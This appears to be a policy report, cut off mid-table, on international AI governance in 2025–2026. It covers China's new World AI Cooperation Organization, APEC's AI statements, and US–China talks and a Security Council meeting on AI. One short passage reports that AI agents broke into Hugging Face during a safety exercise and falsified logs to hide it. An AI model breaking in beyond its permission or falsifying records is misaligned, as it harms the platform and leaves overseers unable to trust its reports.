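According to the official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote international cooperation and global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

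Russia's foreign ministry published the agreement, and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that WAICO will use the UN as a central platform and help countries exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and teaching, and bring AI into industry and medicine. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet countries, lists three main functions for WAICO: harmonizing technical standards, making AI products work together, and supporting open-source AI. The Kazakh draft limited WAICO to civilian purposes, the same limit found in the UN's texts on AI.

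These accounts mention safety only as a general aim. The RCC refers to promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, and the Kazakh draft refers to common approaches to developing AI safely. None of the accounts describes a duty to report incidents, a test for dangerous capabilities, a limit on what members may build or a right to inspect anything. Harmonized standards could eventually include safety tests, but they could equally cover matters unrelated to safety, such as file formats.

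The same accounts do not explain how WAICO makes decisions or who pays for it. Both will determine how much control China has. The other members could outvote China if each member has one vote, but not if decisions require consensus, which would give China a veto. If China pays most of the budget, it may have nearly as much control without one.

China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced this on 9 November 2026, when he was still talking about preparing the organization and getting it running. Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's records. Клерк.ру says the agreement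 takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The names of all 29 original signatories come from *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the entertainment site Supercar Blondie. The list fits the count of ten African and twelve Asian countries in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

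| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
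| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

These make 37, and Guo counted 38 founding members in November.

No member of NATO or the European Union is on the list, and neither are Japan, South Korea, Australia or Israel. India is also missing. It hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and wants to speak for developing countries itself. Singapore stayed out too, as did the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states that are spending heavily on data centres.

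WAICO's membership extends beyond China's political friends to countries with close Western ties, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. But China is the only member whose companies build frontier AI. A limit that WAICO's members agreed on would therefore leave out the United States, which has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI clusters.

### What China has kept since 2023, and what it has changed

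Three texts published since the proposal set out China's aims. The first is the plan issued by the 2025 conference in Shanghai, translated as Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The second is Xi's speech at the next conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. The third is a position paper that Chinese diplomats gave to a UN forum on cyber security in New York days later.

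Much of this repeats the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. China still wants wider access to AI, which the action plan describes as a possible "international public good". Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also still objects to American restrictions without naming them. Its position paper opposed technological monopolies, exclusive arrangements and severed supply chains, according to Tao and Sun's *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

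China's position on *sovereignty* has shifted in emphasis. In 2023 China mainly asked foreign suppliers to obey local laws. The position paper adds that buyers should be free to choose AI products, a point China's ambassador had also made in Geneva two weeks earlier. A foreign ministry spokesman called digital sovereignty China's second important principle for cyberspace, after cyber sovereignty.

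The US government had just illustrated this argument. On 12 June, citing national security, it tried to stop people living outside the United States from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, note that the company then suspended access to both worldwide. A ministry or hospital abroad that relied on those models could do nothing about it. Customers of a Chinese cloud service would be no safer if Beijing ordered a similar cut-off, but they could keep using any model they had already downloaded.

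That gives open models a larger place in China's case than they had in 2023, when the Initiative mentioned open-source terms in passing. Chinese companies now offer strong models free of charge, so the principle fits their commercial strategy. The safety objection to open release has also grown stronger, because the models are more capable. The published accounts of WAICO list support for open-source AI among its functions, without an exception for dangerous models.

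*Human control* is less prominent. The Initiative asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, and the 2025 action plan includes controllability among its principles. Xinhua's English report on Xi's speech mentions security and ethical challenges but not control. The report is short, so it is weak evidence about the whole speech, but it suggests what Beijing wanted foreign readers to notice.

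The largest change concerns the UN. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN framework on a new institution to govern AI. Two years later it proposed an institution outside the UN, though in the action plan it also backed the UN's planned panel and dialogue. The proposal may have been partly a response to a setback at the UN. In June 2025 negotiators in New York dropped the government plenary that China and the G77 wanted, and Li proposed WAICO seven weeks later. Chinese officials gave other reasons, and a project of this size probably took longer than seven weeks to prepare. But WAICO could give Beijing the government-led body it failed to get from the UN.

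### Catastrophic risk as a separate concern

Several Chinese researchers treat catastrophic risk as a separate subject. Zeng Yi raised the risk of human extinction before the Security Council in 2023. In Shanghai in July 2025, the week Li proposed WAICO, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign researchers in calling for verifiable red lines for advanced AI. Chinese regulators have adopted some of these concerns. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks to manage.

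Chinese diplomats have made proposals that would help with such risks. The action plan calls for a system to test AI for risks, and for governments to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The position paper of July 2026 calls more specifically for a global standard and system for testing how much cyber risk large AI models pose. The Scientific Panel had documented that risk three weeks earlier. China had already called for testing by levels of risk in 2023, but it had not said which risk or whether the system would be international.

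The proposal still leaves out who would write the tests, who would run them and whether a company would have to show its results to a foreign government. China also presented it alongside an appeal to countries not to attack each other's critical infrastructure. American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of preparing for such attacks, which Beijing denies. American officials are therefore likely to ask first what China would learn about American models, and then what the tests would prevent.

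In other official statements, the main danger is inequality or domination. On the day of the signing, foreign minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that WAICO should keep the world from developing an "intelligence gap" (吳, 2026, *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*). An industry analyst whom Tao and Sun interviewed about the position paper feared that a few major powers or interest groups would use AI to control the world, which is a worry about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. The evidence is harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When China says AI should be "safe", it may mean safe from a rogue model, a data leak or a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party.

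WAICO's priorities partly reflect its audience, since diplomats recruiting governments will talk about what governments want. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings. WAICO's priorities are therefore a poor guide to what Beijing privately fears, but a better one to what the organization will work on. Catastrophic risk is not prominent among them.

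### A supplement to the UN or a rival

Chinese officials present WAICO and support for the UN process as parts of one policy. According to 24 Chasa (2026), China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, did so on 31 July when he briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organizations on the Shanghai conference, and he promised to discuss the main questions of AI governance at the UN. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative.

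Guterres's presence was useful to Beijing, but his words are not strong evidence of WAICO's ties to the UN. He was describing WAICO's origins, which are hard to dispute. He also said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", which describes the UN, with its 193 members, much better than an organization with 38. The reference to the UN Charter is not strong evidence either, because NATO's founding treaty opens with a similar commitment and NATO is not part of the UN. WAICO is an independent organization and does not answer to the General Assembly.

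China's conduct is better evidence, and it suggests that China does not want to replace the UN. China supported the appointment of the Scientific Panel when the United States opposed it, and sent its ambassador to speak in Geneva. It also took its proposal for a cyber testing standard to a UN forum in the same month that it founded WAICO. If China wanted to replace the UN, it would more likely have saved the proposal for WAICO. According to Brookings, a Chinese state-backed academy had also used the AI for Good summit, run by the UN's telecommunication agency, earlier in July to invite organizations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating AI models.

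Brookings nevertheless sees WAICO as part of a Chinese ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that other analysts describe it more narrowly, as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI law and the G7. Under that description, WAICO would compete with groups of rich countries that had left out most of its members, but not necessarily with the UN.

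WAICO is most likely to compete with the UN over capacity-building. The UN is setting up its own network of training centres, and Guterres has been preparing proposals for a global AI fund, but neither has much money. If WAICO offers training and computing power sooner, developing countries will have less reason to press for the UN versions, and Chinese donors will have somewhere else to send their contributions. Poorer countries might not mind, since they would get help either way, but they would depend more on one government for it.

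WAICO may also outlast part of the UN's work. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If governments do not renew it, perhaps because the United States objects to the expense, WAICO's meetings could become the main regular place where developing countries discuss AI, with China as host and the United States absent. For now, the evidence is consistent with WAICO working alongside the UN and giving Beijing an alternative if the UN disappoints it.

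WAICO could help AI safety coordination even without American members. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, China could ask WAICO's other members to adopt it, and some of them might listen to China more readily than to the United States. But WAICO could hinder coordination if its standards for testing AI differed from those American companies use, because the results would be harder to compare.

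### Exports and influence

Chinese companies stand to gain from WAICO. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, according to Xinhua. If the members adopt technical standards based on Chinese products, those products will be easier to sell and harder to replace. Free models can also help, because their users may later pay for Chinese cloud services, equipment or engineers. At the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI projects in more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation on computing, open AI and security, according to Brookings.

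China also gains standing. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and was presenting itself as the voice of countries left behind in AI. In Shanghai, Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership. Wang said China had founded WAICO with "like-minded" countries, a term American officials also use for their preferred partners.

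It is harder to establish whether exports and influence are the *main* purpose. The members have their own interests, and a country can benefit from Chinese training while China benefits from providing it. WAICO's budget and contracts will provide better evidence. The claim that it provides a public good will look stronger if its projects are open to suppliers from any country, and weaker if they all run on Chinese models and equipment, which would suggest that it exists mainly to sell them.

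The United States is also recruiting partners. The State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. According to Brookings, the initiative had 24 signatories by the end of its second summit in June 2026, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a separate statement favouring growth in AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that summit and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai about three weeks later.

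## APEC's AI programme from Gyeongju to Shenzhen

APEC issued four main texts on AI between November 2025 and November 2026: the APEC AI Initiative, two statements from meetings in the Chinese city of Chengdu, and the Shenzhen Outlook. Either the United States or China can block wording in an APEC text, so these texts show what both governments would accept. During the same period, China was founding its own AI organization and the United States voted against the members of the UN's Scientific Panel.

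### The programme adopted at Gyeongju

APEC's leaders adopted the AI Initiative in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. The text (APEC, 2025) describes a programme for 2026 to 2030 that aims to use AI to increase economic growth, help every member share in the change, and attract more investment in the data centres, networks and power supplies that AI needs.

Most of the actions are things that governments may do if they wish:

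- Each economy can review how ready it is for AI and how AI is affecting it.
- Governments can exchange policies and good practice on developing and adopting AI.
- They can train civil servants, workers, small businesses and the public.
- They can look for ways to finance AI infrastructure together with private companies.

No economy has to carry out a review or publish the result. The leaders mostly "encourage", "promote" and "support", and they acknowledge that members have "different approaches to their respective AI policies".

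The Initiative does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance". The closest it comes is a promise to continue efforts on "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability". The leaders mention responsible use of AI only as something to teach the public, in the hope that consumers will trust AI products more. They also promise to "facilitate benchmarking opportunities", which in this passage means comparing governments' policies, not testing AI models.

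The two governments had already accepted more than this at the UN. In the American resolution of March 2024, both agreed to encourage testing before deployment and the reporting of incidents afterwards. APEC's focus on trade and growth explains part of the difference, but the change of government in Washington probably explains more.

Donald Trump had left South Korea before the leaders met, but the Initiative still needed American consent. Reuters reported that analysts saw Washington's influence in the leaders' main declaration, which omitted the previous year's references to multilateralism and the World Trade Organization (*Asia Pacific leaders call for shared trade benefits*, The Standard). Another version of the Reuters report noted that the summit's texts contained nothing on AI regulation (*Asia-Pacific Leaders Call for Shared Trade Benefits*, MarineLink).

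American negotiators had little to object to in the Initiative, which required no new law and no money from Washington. Its most concrete project, an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information-sharing, is to be South Korea's alone, "self-funded and independently operated". China got a programme centred on capacity-building, which it had been asking for at the UN, but it got less on safety. Xi (2025) told the leaders at Gyeongju that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and promoted his proposed world AI organization, but the Initiative contains neither idea.

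In the main declaration, the leaders acknowledged that AI and other new technologies, together with demographic change, have "profound and long-term implications" for their economies. The declaration, published by The Korea Herald as *Full text of 2025 APEC leaders' Gyeongju Declaration* (2025), then discusses practical uses such as faster customs procedures.

### Two statements in Chengdu

APEC's texts first mentioned risk the following summer, when China was host. On 23 July 2026 the ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy met in Chengdu, chaired by Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology. Their joint statement (APEC, 2026) is in the name of the APEC ministers as a group, so all 21 economies presumably consented to it.

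China hosted a separate High-Level Forum on AI in the same city the next day. According to APEC (2026), business leaders, researchers and representatives of international organizations attended along with ministers and senior officials. The forum's statement, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), was issued in the name of "APEC member economies" but does not list the economies represented. Its sentence on open-source AI is almost identical to the ministers', which suggests that government officials had cleared both texts. The ministers' statement still carries more weight, because everyone who issued it held government office.

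The ministers acknowledged "risks such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI". They were most worried about scams, which they said threatened people's savings and undermined trust in the digital economy. They called on members to exchange information about these risks and encouraged them to share good practice on technical standards, data protection and protecting children online. They also encouraged companies to "enhance accountability", without specifying to whom companies should be accountable.

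"Deliberate misuse" covers a criminal who uses AI to imitate a victim's relative, and it could cover a terrorist who asks a model for help with a virus. It does not cover an AI agent that disobeys its instructions, because nobody intends that. The UN's Scientific Panel had warned about both dangers three weeks earlier, but the ministers addressed only misuse.

The forum's statement goes slightly further, with a first heading on the "secure development and deployment of AI" and encouragement for governments to "consider policies that address risks". This at least directs attention to the people who build AI as well as those who abuse it. But an American official can read "secure" narrowly, as protection against hackers and thieves. The Chinese version, 中国网信网's *APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明* (2026), uses the word *anquan*, which can also mean "safe". Each government could therefore accept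 the heading without settling whether it referred to AI safety, a term JD Vance had set aside in Paris the year before.

Both Chengdu statements encourage members to support open-source models that have "strong security assurance through development and deployment". This was useful to China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models. The condition might also have reassured governments that worry about such models, but neither statement explains what would count as assurance. The Scientific Panel had rated developers' ability to prevent misuse of open models as "almost none", so few powerful open models would meet the condition if governments applied it strictly.

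The forum's participants made two requests that are not in the statement. They asked AI developers for greater transparency and governments for "interoperable governance approaches", meaning national rules that differ but can work together, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). They also said that the next challenge had shifted from developing more powerful models to putting AI to use. That is a natural view for economies that buy most of their AI, but it doesn't cover what American and Chinese laboratories will build next.

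### Why the Shenzhen text is an "Outlook"

In August 2026 Chen Xu, the Chinese ambassador who chaired APEC's senior officials, still hoped for an "ambitious Shenzhen Declaration" (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026). On 19 November the leaders instead adopted the "2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook".

China chose the new name, according to an unnamed Reuters source cited in the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). The article does not give China's reason. A member of Taiwan's delegation said that participants had different views of the change, according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC深圳峰會閉幕 會議提出「深圳展望」* (2026). China may have wanted a softer word to make agreement easier, or a grander one to suit its plans to build an "Asia-Pacific community".

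Chinese state media still used the word "declaration" at times. Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a leaders' declaration that "sets out the Shenzhen Outlook", and APEC's website lists the text among the leaders' declarations. The name makes no legal difference, since APEC declarations are not binding either.

The negotiators also argued about what to call AI. Taiwan's delegation told 聯合新聞網 that China had hoped for consensus on the evening of 17 November, but that many economies still disagreed about the text a day later. The delegation said the main disputes were over concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). It warned against treating these disputes simply as a confrontation between the United States and China, and said that APEC's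 talks may run to the last moment in any year. The Russian and Chinese accounts of the final text use the ordinary words for artificial intelligence.

### What the leaders agreed on AI

The Outlook has 23 points, most of them about trade, supply chains, energy and jobs. The Kremlin published it in Russian on the day it was adopted, and Xinhua reported its contents in Chinese. APEC's own page for the text still returned an error when the Taiwanese reporter tried it.

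Two passages deal with AI directly. In one, the leaders praise APEC's efforts to advance work such as the AI Initiative. In the other, they call on economies to act against data leaks, online fraud and the "deliberate improper use of artificial intelligence and other new technologies for unlawful purposes" (translated from Russian). Вести.ru, which carries the quotation, places it in a separate statement on jobs that the leaders adopted the same day, but the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) and the Taiwanese report both list these risks in the Outlook itself.

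The leaders asked governments to take measures against these risks, while their ministers in July had called for innovation to address them and for exchanges of information. But the words "for unlawful purposes" limit which risks are covered. Each government decides what is unlawful in its own territory, so a state that uses AI against its own citizens under its own laws does not have to change anything. According to Vedomosti, the Outlook also contains a reminder that APEC cooperation is voluntary and not legally binding.

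| Text | Safety and security | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative, 1 November 2025 | "Secure and reliable adoption" | None named | Voluntary exchange of policies |
| Ministers' statement, 23 July 2026 | A "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient" digital environment | Data breaches, online scams, "deliberate misuse of AI" | Voluntary exchange of good practice |
| Forum statement, 24 July 2026 | "Secure development and deployment" | Mentioned but not named | Governments should "consider policies that address risks" |
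| Shenzhen Outlook, 19 November 2026 | Security of digital transactions, protection of data | Data leaks, online fraud, deliberate misuse of AI for unlawful purposes | Praise for work such as the AI Initiative |

The Standard (2026) reported that Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called the Outlook the most consequential achievement in APEC's history. The newspaper's account of the summit's results also lists AI governance among the priorities. City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, called the Outlook a "four-year roadmap" for AI governance, digital trade and supply chains.

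ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) is more sceptical. The Paraguayan newspaper noted that observers had expected China to push hardest for free trade and the regulation of AI, but on AI the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions". The wording in the table supports this reading, since the Outlook adds no rule, institution or deadline on AI. The 2027 to 2030 period belongs to a separate framework on digital trade, and the leaders had adopted their five-year AI programme a year earlier in South Korea.

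Wang could fairly claim a smaller success, because in 2026 the United States joined a text that praised APEC's work on the AI Initiative. It could have disowned the initiative, as it disowned the UN's work on AI.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

In brief remarks to the other leaders, Trump boasted about the American economy and vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV. His officials had been saying much the same about the UN for over a year. The published accounts of the Outlook mention no measures that would regulate AI, so he could accept the text that same day without contradicting his vow.

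In his opening remarks, Xi (2026) presented openness as the main issue and asked for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology. He did not name the United States in that passage, but it had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced AI technology earlier that week. Experts told the Associated Press that the change closed a loophole through which China had used billions of dollars' worth of the best Nvidia chips. Xi and other Asian leaders also said that AI needed to be shared fairly and regulated for the sake of financial stability, cybersecurity and equitable growth.

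At the business summit on 18 November, Xi had asked for deeper cooperation in "the digital economy and artificial intelligence", quoted in Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). He described it and a green transition as sources of growth.

Other speakers also focused on AI's benefits. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung told the business summit that developing countries and small companies should share in them, and warned that cooperation only among the leading AI economies could deepen economic divisions. He added that industry could not make good use of even the best AI without advanced chips and reliable energy, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges APEC economies to harness AI for growth* (2026). Vladimir Putin offered to share Russian expertise in AI on terms that would protect other countries' sovereignty and data, Vedomosti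 reported. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the leaders that those who are slow with AI will lose out.

Georgieva's warning helps explain why APEC's texts contain so little about AI's dangers. Most of APEC's leaders govern economies that could lose investment and jobs if they adopt AI too slowly, and they can do little about how frontier AI is built. Trump and Xi could do much more about it, and they discussed AI in their meetings that year, outside APEC's agenda.

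### What China gained as host, and what it lost to consensus

As host, China could choose what the other members discussed. It organized a forum on AI, obtained a statement in the members' name and secured support for open-source models in both Chengdu texts. The leaders adopted the Outlook and three other documents, on trade, connectivity and innovation. The Outlook's subtitle echoes the theme China had chosen for the year.

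China had less success with AI risk. On 16 November, at the senior officials' last meeting before the summit, it proposed a statement on the digital economy and AI for human well-being. The proposal covered the risks of unsafe AI development and widening digital divides, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026). Three days later the leaders adopted a statement whose Chinese title, as given by Xinhua, mentions emerging technologies, employment and prosperity but not AI. The Russian magazine Profile (2026) still included AI in its description of the statement's subject.

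The published summaries of the Outlook and this statement mention the misuse of AI but not its unsafe development. The omission matters for frontier AI because unsafe development, unlike misuse, is something only the companies that build models can do. No government has publicly said it asked for the change, and some of the original wording may survive in the full statement. But a reference to unsafe development would have been hard to reconcile with Trump's promise to oppose attempts to regulate or stifle AI.

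Participants in the business summit called on APEC to create a "responsible, safe, controllable" system of AI governance that also encouraged innovation, Vedomosti reported, citing the news agency RIA Novosti. They sent this document, the Shenzhen Initiative, to the APEC leaders, who neither endorsed its language nor took up the proposed system. TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses* attributes the document to the economies, but it came from the business summit, which was hosted by a Chinese trade-promotion council. "Controllable" is a common term in Chinese AI policy, and the Chinese hosts evidently found it easier to win support for this wording from executives than from 20 other governments.

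Some wording in the leaders' text suits Washington better. The leaders supported "market-oriented" and "innovation-driven" approaches to digital technology, according to etnet's *【聚焦ＡＰＥＣ】APEC領導人會議達成《深圳展望》* (2026). The Chengdu forum had praised AI policies of the same kind. If the US delegation was the one asking for "SI", the United States did not get everything it wanted either.

### Money and timetables

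*Skills* have the clearest source of funding. South Korea has promised to pay for the Asia-Pacific AI Center, though the Initiative gives no budget or opening date. In Shenzhen, Lee also promised to share his country's experience with AI in factories and to expand exchanges of skilled workers. Xi announced 20 million US dollars for practical cooperation in APEC, four times what members contribute to its central budget in a year. Some of this money could go to AI training, but the Taiwanese report mentions no share set aside for AI.

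The forum's participants promised to help data move across borders while strengthening the trust of consumers and businesses. The framework on digital trade runs from 2027 to 2030 and covers paperless trade, customs and online commerce. It could help companies send customs forms abroad, but it has little to do with whether a government can inspect a model's training data.

Work on *standards* has no funding or set date. The ministers listed technical standards among the subjects on which members could voluntarily share good practice, but they did not propose a particular standard or choose anyone to write one.

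APEC has scheduled meetings where *secure deployment* can be discussed, but it has no budget for it. In the forum's statement, members committed to organizing discussions of AI policy at the plenary meetings of the Digital Economy Steering Group, which oversees APEC's digital policy. The agenda is to include innovation, adoption, access and "other emerging issues". The last category would allow a government to raise a dangerous capability or a serious incident if no other member objected.

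The steering group and APEC's telecommunications group are to review progress on the AI Initiative together every year, with a final review in 2030. Members will share information about what they have done, but the leaders set no targets for judging it, so a government could satisfy the Initiative by reporting a training course every year until 2030.

Vietnam will chair the next round. The digital and AI ministers have agreed to meet there in 2027, before the leaders do. As of early December 2026, Vietnam was not known to have announced a theme for the year or a plan for AI. It joined China's AI organization in July, so Beijing may find it a sympathetic host. Vietnam would still need American consent for any text that addressed unsafe AI development.

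## The Security Council and the US-China dialogue in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen during the APEC summit in November. Through these meetings, their governments resumed the direct talks on AI that had lapsed after one round in Geneva in 2024. Meanwhile, American officials repeatedly told the UN to stay out of governing AI. In late September, the US expressed both its support for direct talks with China and its opposition to UN governance within two days.

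### From Beijing to the eve of the Washington summit

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. He and Xi agreed that their governments would open a dialogue on AI. Outside analysts welcomed this with some caution. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and expected later meetings to limit risks without settling the main conflicts. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful and thought the visit had helped put AI into a "more pragmatic framework".

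Before the visit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to top the September agenda.

Asia Times also reported a theory popular with Chinese commentators that the Americans wanted to talk because they feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 partners for its new AI organization in July. The timing makes this less likely, since the presidents had agreed on the dialogue two months before the signing.

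Also that July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done. The incident gave both governments a more practical reason to talk.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials on the weekend before the summit. The talks were part of trade consultations, which the Chinese side called "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said they had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, the Arabic news site Arab48 reported. Those risks were much easier to discuss than hacking by the two states themselves would have been, because either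 government could be the victim and neither had to admit to anything.

Security officials and diplomats had led the Geneva talks in 2024, whereas the Treasury was now handling AI alongside tariffs. Its negotiators already met their Chinese counterparts regularly, which made a quick result more likely. But a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

### The Security Council, 23 September

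France, which held the Council's presidency in September, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The day before, Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also dismissed AI's risks as a "hoax", according to the Reuters report *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, in The Straits Times.

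Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic then asked the Council for much of what Trump had rejected. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). His requests were more technical:

- common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are;
- fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents;
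- secure channels through which governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure could share newly found threats.

Amodei started with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of both speeches. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, but its list of Amodei's proposals matches the one in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

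Amodei went further than Altman because his list included a limit and a way to verify it. Altman's requests would help governments detect a danger but would not commit them to stop anything. Both men had commercial reasons to prefer common standards, which would bind their competitors as well. But a company that wanted only to avoid regulation would probably not have asked for outsiders to assess its models.

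The other two speakers also asked for better information about incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what an agent did. He said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

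Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that talks between countries, in the Council or elsewhere, must not "drift towards global governance", the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. He argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and that each country should make laws for its own people. He said the Council and similar bodies should concentrate on "sharing best practices to build domestic capacity".

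China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge in a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He called for open-source AI and said technology giants should submit to regulation and public oversight. He also wanted countries to improve their emergency response and cross-border cooperation when AI causes harm. He said humans must always make the final decision when militaries use AI. He supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and invited more countries to join the organization China had founded in Shanghai, Xinhua reported.

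Most of this repeated positions China had held since 2023. The passage on emergencies came closest to the speakers' requests, though Fu did not say who should warn whom.

The other permanent members were also divided. According to Xinhua, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be better prepared for accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, a position close to Washington's. There was little sign that all five would let a binding decision on AI pass.

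### What the Washington summit produced

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for closer communication on AI and said both countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control. That evening the presidents had dinner with technology executives, including Altman, who had addressed the Council the day before.

The White House published the results late the next night in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The few lines on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents.

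China's foreign ministry issued a one-page statement on 26 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* said the statement gave little detail but reported the same two results. The two governments' accounts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House wrote that both countries had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which politely acknowledges the term without adopting it.

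| Subject | White House | Chinese statement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
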